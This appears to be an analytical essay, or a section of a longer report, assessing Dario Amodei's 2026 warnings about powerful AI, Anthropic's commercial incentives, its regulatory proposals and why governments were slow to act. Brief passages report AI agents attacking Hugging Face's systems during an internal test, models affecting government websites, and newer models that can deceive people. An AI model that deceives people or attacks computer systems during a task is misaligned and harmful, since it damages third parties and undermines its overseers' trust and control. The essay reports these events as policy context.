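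Amodei has given dates and named things that could prove him wrong, such as models never fully mastering work that is hard to check. He is less good at accepting that a forecast has failed. When his forecast that AI would write 90% of code passed its deadline, he told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places". A sceptic who treated a failed forecast this way would risk being accused of interpretive denial.

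Amodei also told Patel it was "crazy" to say that a country of geniuses won't exist by 2035. His own estimate leaves a 10% chance that it won't, which is too high to dismiss as crazy. The median expert on the LEAP panel thought AGI would probably arrive after 2035. The "crazy" remark is better evidence than the tsunami remark that Amodei sometimes treats an ordinary disagreement about dates as a failure to think clearly.

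Cohen's third category, implicatory denial, might also apply to Amodei, since someone who believes AI could be catastrophic and builds it anyway might be avoiding the implication of his own belief. Kamath made a similar point when he compared Amodei to a rich man who says capitalism is bad but keeps accumulating money. Amodei answered that he doesn't think AI is bad, only that it needs steering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues more fully that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by setting standards that others copy, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is a reasoned position, so the charge of implicatory denial fails. But he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him to stop.

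### Is AI like a tsunami?

Sinha argues that the words people use for AI distort how they understand it and misdirect policy. Amodei's comparison is a good example. Once a tsunami is on the horizon, it will arrive whatever anyone does, and the only sensible response is to run. It brings no benefits, and nobody built it. People on the beach can disagree only about whether it exists.

Amodei doesn't believe that AI is literally like a tsunami. Later in the same interview, he compared developing it to driving a car towards a good place while steering around trees and potholes, and perhaps slowing down for a while. In the November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The car comparison is much closer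 than the tsunami to the view he has argued for at length.

The tsunami metaphor does describe how AI looks to most people. Kamath's listeners have no say in what Anthropic trains next, and Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible because too many others can build AI. For a young programmer in Bangalore, powerful AI would come from outside, and preparing for it would be more useful than debating whether it should exist.

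The tsunami comparison is misleading for governments and Anthropic. It leaves out people who accept that AI is advancing fast and want to discuss how to deploy it, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. It may even encourage implicatory denial, because people who think nothing can stop a disaster have little reason to work on preventing it. The car comparison would have been duller, but it would have prompted Amodei's listeners to ask who controls AI's development.

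## Whether Amodei's interests discredit the warning

Amodei runs a company that sells the technology he warns about, so people reasonably wonder what he gains by saying that human-level AI is close. The warning might help sell Claude, because a product that will soon match human intelligence sounds worth paying for. It might lead to rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. It might also raise Anthropic's valuation. Critics often make all three charges at once, but each needs its own evidence, and Amodei answers some much better than others.

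### Customers

Kamath raised the suspicion politely, asking whether a company with shareholders has to project humility. He later said he had heard Amodei and Hassabis talk in person at Davos about AI leaders slowing down together, and that such talk makes people on social media more distrustful. He advised Amodei to be more openly capitalistic. If Kamath is right about the distrust, projecting humility is a poor way to win customers, which counts a little against his suspicion.

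In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei replies that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest" and that calling your own models dangerous is not an effective marketing strategy. That seems right about danger, since few companies want to buy software that might get out of control. But his reply doesn't address the tsunami passage's claim about ability, that the models will soon match human intelligence, which is also what a salesman would say. Kamath's fear of missing out had led him to learn Anthropic's tools, so urgency can sell Claude whether or not Amodei intends it to. Quartz made a similar point about the January essay, describing it as a threat assessment that "also reads as a positioning statement."

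### Investors

Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* noted that, in the week of the January essay, Anthropic was reportedly on track to raise $20 billion, twice its original target. Kamath put the company's value in February at about $380 billion and its yearly revenue at about $15 billion. On 19 November, Anthropic went public at $83 a share in the largest initial offering on record, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

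The price investors paid for Anthropic more than quadrupled within nine months, but its revenue grew about as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The company was worth about 25 times its yearly revenue in February and about 26 times in November. Revenue growth can therefore explain the whole increase without Amodei's warnings. But investors who pay 25 times revenue already expect a great deal of future growth, and Amodei benefits when they believe in it.

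The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is a better test because its readers were deciding whether to buy shares. In it, the company states that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

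The length proves little, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found only brief mentions of existential risk. He thinks Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. If talk of catastrophe raised the share price, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize it in the prospectus, so the brief mentions support Amodei's claim that danger doesn't sell. The prospectus was less restrained about AI's potential. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market while it prepared to sell shares.

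Investors didn't punish Amodei's later warnings either. On 30 November he published an essay about slowing AI down, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. They had fallen below the offer price the week before. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes these figures from Reuters. The rise added about $130 billion to the company's market value. One morning's trading can have many causes, but this gain makes it harder to argue that such essays cost the company money.

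### Rules that burden rivals

Kamath also suggested that if Amodei's warnings led to regulation, newcomers would find it harder to compete. He called this regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. It can happen because much of the cost of following a rule is fixed. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 10%.

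Amodei said he didn't agree "at all", and pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to disclose their safety and security tests. He said it exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue, so it applies only to Anthropic and three or four others. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, while legislators were still considering it. Amodei's defence mostly holds for SB 53, although the law exempts smaller companies from a little less than he said. The $500 million line applies to the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must still publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. At roughly $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, that much compute costs about $140 million, so few small companies will reach the limit.

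It holds less well for a later proposal. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, wrote on X in October that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the draft treats any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier system. That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold, or about $14 million of compute on the same estimate, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The cost will keep falling as chips improve. Unless the draft also exempts companies by revenue, Sacks is right about its reach. He also said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, which is close to what Amodei told Kamath he wanted.

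Sacks had already attacked Amodei's September call for a slower pace. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks wanted the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to a government approval system. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) summarizes Sacks's point as saying that the companies don't need Washington's permission. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture."

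Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make its large competitors adopt practices it already has. An exemption for start-ups doesn't answer this subtler charge. One proposal is to give outside evaluators the same access to a company as its employees. Karpf doubts the evaluators would be much of a check. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects evaluators earning a fifth of their colleagues' pay to end up applying for those jobs.

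The competitive advantage Karpf describes is real, but an honest reformer would gain it too, because a company that believes a precaution is necessary will adopt it first and then want everyone else to do the same. A proposal that Anthropic didn't already follow would be better evidence of its motives.

### Amodei's defence by deeds

Amodei repeatedly asked Kamath to judge Anthropic by what it does. His main example was from 2022, when the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out. He said Anthropic held it back for fear of starting an arms race, and that this gave the world a few more months but probably meant giving up the lead in consumer AI.

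His account predates the interview. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. But both accounts come from the company. How much the decision reveals about his beliefs also depends on what he expected to lose, which was probably less than it appears now, because few people in mid-2022 expected hundreds of millions of people to want a chatbot.

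Amodei also told Kamath that Anthropic had called for regulation when "all the other companies" and the US administration opposed it. This is an exaggeration, since OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Amodei gave another example, Anthropic's position on chip policy, which angered some of its suppliers. But the tighter controls on exports to China that Anthropic supports also hold back its Chinese competitors.

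His claim to have disagreed publicly with the administration has much better support. Transformer reported in January that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapon targeting and domestic surveillance as a condition of a $200 million contract. In late February, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. The contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, but the label could cost the company more by driving away other customers who sell to the military. In October, Anthropic still listed the dispute among the risks to investors.

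This is the strongest of Amodei's examples because an opponent imposed the cost, so Anthropic couldn't have staged it. It shows that the company is willing to lose money over weapons and surveillance. But someone who thought human-level AI was fifty years away could take the same stand, so it is weak evidence that Amodei believes his forecast.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy more compute

Patel tested that belief more directly when he asked why Anthropic wasn't buying all the compute it could. He argued that one system that could do everything a Nobel laureate does would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expected millions of them within three years should want every chip it could get.

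Amodei answers that a company would go bankrupt if it ordered too much compute. Whether it would depends on how fast its revenue grows. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The table gives the figures for his example, assuming the company had ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027.

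| Revenue growth | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Yearly shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

In Patel's transcript, Amodei says that being "off by only a year" would destroy Anthropic. If he ordered too little compute, the company would turn customers away and have less for research, but it would survive.

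Patel objected that he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses, since they could start their own companies if customers were slow to hire them. Amodei agreed that the demand would come, but thought it might take a year or two after the technology arrived, and conceivably five. He also pointed out that the industry was building at about the rate Patel expected. It was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and if that tripled every year, it would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt, the yearly cost would be $3–4.5 trillion.

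Amodei's caution is compatible with his forecast. Suppose the trillion-dollar order would double Anthropic's value if revenue arrived on time and wipe it out otherwise, while a smaller order would leave its value unchanged. The larger order is then worth making only if revenue has a better than 50% chance of arriving on time. Amodei gave roughly even odds that the technology would arrive within one to three years, and revenue has to come after that, so someone who sincerely believed his forecast should decline the larger order.

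Since then, events have made Amodei look too cautious, if anything. Mowshowitz reports that revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which he considers disappointing for Anthropic. Another rise of that size would bring fourth-quarter revenue to an annual rate of about $97 billion, close to the tenfold growth that Amodei had been afraid to count on. Mowshowitz also puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Committing that much would be reckless for a company that privately expected AI to stall.

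### Too mild for the danger described

Other critics accept the warning but complain that Amodei doesn't act on it. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that Amodei described a civilisational emergency in his January essay, then proposed starting with transparency laws and leaving binding rules for later. SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, passed 34 months after ChatGPT came out. Amodei thought powerful AI might be only 12 to 24 months away. On that schedule, the emergency could arrive before legislators had finished passing transparency laws.

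Hashim also noted that Amodei worried about undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in Anthropic. He concluded that Amodei's mild proposals made it too easy to dismiss the warnings as a chief executive "crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor."

His argument about timing is sound, but mild proposals are weak evidence that Amodei doesn't believe what he says. Politicians often ask for less than they want because they expect to get nothing otherwise, and Hashim agrees that the political will was lacking. The criticism is also weaker than it was in January, because Amodei has since called for binding federal law.

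Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei still hasn't gone far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time for an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

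*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced part of the November essay on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter RogerDearnaley defended Amodei's position. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance when a competitor does, the commenter argued, then Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone, even if a 20% risk of disaster is appalling. The logic is valid, but the head of any AI company who trusts himself more than his rivals can make the same calculation. If they all do, nobody stops, and each can sincerely believe he is reducing the risk.

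### How much an interested speaker's word should count

Yann LeCun advises against listening to chief executives on this subject. He has founded an AI company himself, so a strict version of his rule would exclude some of his own remarks. The rule is also too strong, because ignoring a warning completely makes sense only if the speaker was equally likely to give it whether or not it was true.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

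belief afterwards = (p × a)/(p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the listener's belief beforehand, a is the probability of seeing the evidence if the warning is true, and b is the probability of seeing it if the warning is false. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that human-level AI is close. If it is, the head of an AI company is 90% likely to say so. If it isn't, he is still 60% likely to say so, because he may be mistaken or have something to sell. Hearing the warning changes her belief to:

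(0.30 × 0.90)/(0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.39

Now suppose he does something expensive that he would be 50% likely to do if the warning were true and only 10% likely to do if it were false:

(0.30 × 0.50)/(0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.68

The warning raises her belief by 9 percentage points, and the costly act raises it by 38. The act is less likely than the warning whether or not the warning is true, but it is stronger evidence because it is five times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. For the warning itself, that ratio is only one and a half.

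Repeating the warning adds very little evidence, because someone who has given it once will probably give it again, whatever his reasons. Amodei's many interviews in 2026 should therefore count for only slightly more than one. If she mistakenly treated five warnings as independent evidence, her belief would rise to 76%.

Even the act that goes against his interests needs careful interpretation, because it mainly shows what Amodei believes, and he could be sincere but wrong. Suppose someone in his position would sincerely expect human-level AI soon 80% of the time if it really were close, and 40% of the time if it weren't. Perfect proof of his sincerity would then raise the listener's belief from 30% to only 46%. To reach 68% from his conduct alone, she has to think that people like Amodei seldom fool themselves about this, but they easily might in a company full of believers.

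### The share offering and the delays

Karpf's best evidence against Amodei is that he was "not worried enough to delay going public." But the November offering is weak evidence of whether Amodei believes his warning. Anthropic could be selling shares because it expects to run a country of geniuses and needs enormous sums for compute, or because it has oversold its product and wants to sell while the price is high. It had $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz, but its compute commitments were about six times that.

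The offering matters more for how Anthropic will behave. SAN expects some analysts to call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI releases a stronger model first. Shareholders may complain but be able to do little, because the founders hold a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that appoints most of the board. Their control protects the safety mission from impatient investors but also makes it more dependent on the founders.

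Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced two delays. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the first as an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model to research how to make later models more capable, although Parekh notes that safety and security teams can use it immediately. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

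A fourteen-day wait is a small sacrifice for Anthropic, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. Amodei also describes his voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much might choose something very similar, so the wait should hardly change anyone's mind.

The second delay is a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would use up half of a three-month lead. The delay also partly meets Sacks's demand that companies slow down without waiting for Washington. It went against the expectation of Mowshowitz, who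 had concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

But the LessWrong commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. RogerDearnaley, who defends the delay, believes OpenAI had to slow down by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic gave up less of its lead than the length of the delay would suggest. On the illustrative numbers above, even a delay that proved Amodei's sincerity would leave the listener at 46%.

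Some of the less publicised measures may be harder to fake. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which directly costs it sales. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but not when pretraining starts. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could confirm that date, and they would be more credible than Amodei as long as they aren't hoping to be hired there.

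## Whether lack of awareness explains government inaction

Amodei told Kamath that the public wasn't aware of AI's risks "and therefore governments haven't acted to address them", according to The Singju Post. If lack of awareness was holding governments back, they should have done more as awareness rose. The rest of 2026 offers a partial test of this.

The test works better for officials than for the public. People were already worried about AI in February and gave pollsters much the same answers in the autumn, so public awareness barely changed. Officials, by contrast, saw AI agents break into another company's systems in July, and by September the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for limits.

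### Government policy in February

Some governments had already acted. California had passed SB 53 and New York had passed the RAISE Act, both transparency laws. The European Union's much broader AI Act had imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The American laws mostly required companies to disclose what they were doing about safety, a much weaker measure than letting an official stop a dangerous release.

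The US government wanted AI to develop quickly. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises a White House plan to remove regulations and to consider each state's regulatory climate for AI when allocating money. The plan also prioritised biosecurity and testing AI for national security risks, so its drafters evidently knew about the dangers and preferred studying them to regulating them. Soon after returning to office, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight, which a government that had overlooked AI would not have done.

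The 2026 India AI Impact Summit also suggests that national leaders were aware of AI but more interested in what it could do for their countries than in its safety. Many of them attended, and the title had changed since the first conference in the series, the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

### The June essay

By June, Amodei was giving three explanations for inaction instead of one. First, policymakers who looked only at what AI could already do saw something mundane, like a new consumer app. Second, even if they had wanted to act, they would have struggled to design good rules before it was clear what form the dangers would take. Third, legislatures are slow, and he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

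Only the first explanation concerns lack of awareness, which Amodei thought events had largely corrected. He wrote that evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage AI could do to computer security. He found policymakers more open to acting, although he worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. If he was right in February that lack of awareness caused the inaction, and right that awareness had grown by June, binding rules should have started to follow.

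In June Amodei also asked for more regulation than Anthropic had previously backed. He wanted a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which an aircraft has to pass technical tests before it carries passengers. In 2025 the company had supported transparency laws because it feared that stricter rules, written too early, would create pointless work and miss the real dangers. Amodei says its own voluntary safety policy showed that requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for the same reason.

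The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the detailed framework that Anthropic published with the essay. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to:

- let qualified outsiders test their models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse;
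- publish a safety framework, and a risk report at least every six months;
- report serious security incidents within 15 days;
- hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them.

The government could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Congress could override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

### The September and November proposals

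In September, Amodei asked for slower progress as well as safer products. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Newer models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

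He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because competitors can't legally make some of these agreements on their own. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

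The November sequel turns this into an early outline for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, goes through its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block releases, internal use and training.
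3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model can't help improve future models until a waiting period has passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with two more conditions: states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes.

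The power over training and internal use is the most important addition. In June, Amodei was mainly concerned with models about to be released to customers. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule about releases might not have covered them.

### Objections from Lifland and Sacks

Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators. He also supports the power to block models, even though he expects endless disputes about which ones are too dangerous. He mainly objects that the plan gains too little time. In his group's forecasting model, a 60- to 90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

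Two months is a sixth of the shortest delay Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. An agency could lengthen the wait, and the fifth principle could add further delay. Amodei favours applying that principle by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, whereas Lifland would cap the compute companies use for AI research. Lifland's cap looks easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but have no settled way to measure whether a model is safe enough.

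David Sacks thinks the plan does far too much. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work "at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a good objection to a law that covers those models. But Anthropic's June framework would exempt almost all of their developers through its revenue and research-spending tests, and Sacks doesn't explain why a law couldn't do the same. The drawback of the exemption is that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and customise, leaving few safeguards in place (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

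### What governments did next

| Action in 2026 | Type | Immediate effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU amendment to the AI Act, in force 27 July | Binding law | Later deadlines for high-risk AI; a ban on "nudification" apps |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Diplomacy | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary agreement | Promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight |
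| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, from the summer | Investigation | Demands for documents and testimony |
| California's case against OpenAI, 16 November | Lawsuit | Legal costs, and more if the state wins |
| Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen, November | Statements | None |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact", 30 November | Proposal | None |

Amodei also welcomed an executive order by Trump, describing it in June as an incremental move towards a greater role for government. But a later president can cancel such an order, as Trump did with Biden's.

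The European change was binding, but it mostly loosened the rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new deadlines for high-risk systems. The postponed rules cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so the delay has little bearing on whether AI escapes human control. The ban on apps that make fake nude images, which took effect on 2 December, fits Amodei's theory fairly well because the harm was easy to see and hardly anyone wanted to defend the apps.

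Six AI companies signed the White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Alongside the accord, Trump issued an order renaming AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*). A president who uses that name can hardly believe that the tsunami Amodei describes is an illusion.

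US-China diplomacy on AI produced mostly verbal statements. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), and Amodei applauded the new channel for reporting incidents. Trump said after the Shenzhen talks that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

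The Federal Trade Commission and California had more power over companies because they used existing laws. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the commission was looking for consumer protection violations. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Neither action sets a general rule for training frontier models, although a court victory could change how companies behave.

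### Awareness without laws

Officials became more aware and responded with investigations, talks and promises, but almost no new binding limits on frontier AI followed. In the US, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that lawmakers in both parties already agreed on the need for more guardrails, but that even narrow attempts had failed. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, knew about the problem but doubted that Congress could deal with it, since it couldn't pass a budget. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" he asked.

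Britain is an even clearer case. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned in November that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction, which is very close to Amodei's view. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He may be right that national rules would achieve little for a technology developed mostly elsewhere, but lack of awareness doesn't explain his delay.

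Some officials blame the warnings for the lack of progress. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers and White House advisers complain that AI leaders switch between promising prosperity and predicting doom. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". In June, Amodei had rejected the idea that AI needs better marketing, arguing that people are worried because the risks are real. Moreno's complaint shows that greater awareness can harden opposition to the person raising the alarm, though it doesn't show that silence would have produced a law.

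Awareness also depends on what companies disclose, and in one case Anthropic was partly responsible for what the government didn't know. Curi reports that Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October. One official called the delay "hiding the ball", while Anthropic says it briefed officials once its reviews were complete.

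### Other explanations for the delay

Competition with China is the most familiar alternative explanation. American officials may see the danger but fear that rules would let China catch up. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports for this purpose. At least two of them were already pending in June. If fear of China were the main obstacle, Congress should have found these bills much easier to pass than safety rules, because they would slow China down. Chipmakers have reasons to oppose them, so the comparison isn't perfect. Rivalry with China also can't explain why a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled.

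Opposition from the leading AI companies explains less of governments' inaction than it did in February. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. OpenAI's leaders later proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. But a company can easily support regulation in general and still resist a particular bill. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

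Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, shows how much uncertainty remained about the rules themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, and it defined a catastrophe as an incident that causes at least 50 deaths. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates told The Next Web the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

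The draft left out the September proposals for slowing AI down. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said some of these ideas were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought that offering Congress such a weak starting point was a very bad sign. Cimino's explanation is believable, and it partly excuses Congress. Legislators could hardly have passed Amodei's speed limit in October, when his own company hadn't written it yet, but they could have passed a testing law, since the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June framework both existed.

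The remaining explanation is Amodei's Treebeard one, that legislatures are ordinarily slow. Eleven weeks is a very short time to pass a major law, but legislatures can move faster than usual. Congress passed rescue measures quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and both times the president and the opposing party wanted a deal. The European amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, which is quick for the EU.

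### How many people had to agree

In 2026, how quickly governments acted depended more on how many officials had to agree than on how much they knew. California could sue OpenAI without asking Congress, and the Federal Trade Commission could demand documents on its own authority. The accord needed only the consent of Trump and six companies, who signed it 17 days after Amodei's September essay. A federal law needs the approval of both houses of Congress and normally the president, and Trump led the opposition to such a law. On 14 September he dismissed the calls for limits as a "conspiracy".

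This political explanation fits the year's events better than lack of awareness does. Uncertainty about the rules is the second-best explanation, because it gave reluctant politicians a respectable reason to wait. Awareness probably helped put AI on the agenda, and it may be necessary for a strong law. But Amodei's argument holds only if lack of awareness was the main reason for government inaction, and by the autumn it wasn't.

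Trump seems to have accepted that AI is extremely powerful while rejecting the regulation its makers wanted. His "conspiracy" remark may look like the denial Amodei described, and Max Stier, who runs the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, told the Associated Press that political leaders seemed not to understand the crisis. But two weeks after the remark, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence. His apparent position resembles that of the accelerationists Amodei mentioned to Kamath, and more information about AI's power might only make such people keener to go faster.

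The next Congress will be a better test of Amodei's theory. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's latest proposals, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. If enough of them change their votes for that reason, the theory will look much stronger than it did in 2026.
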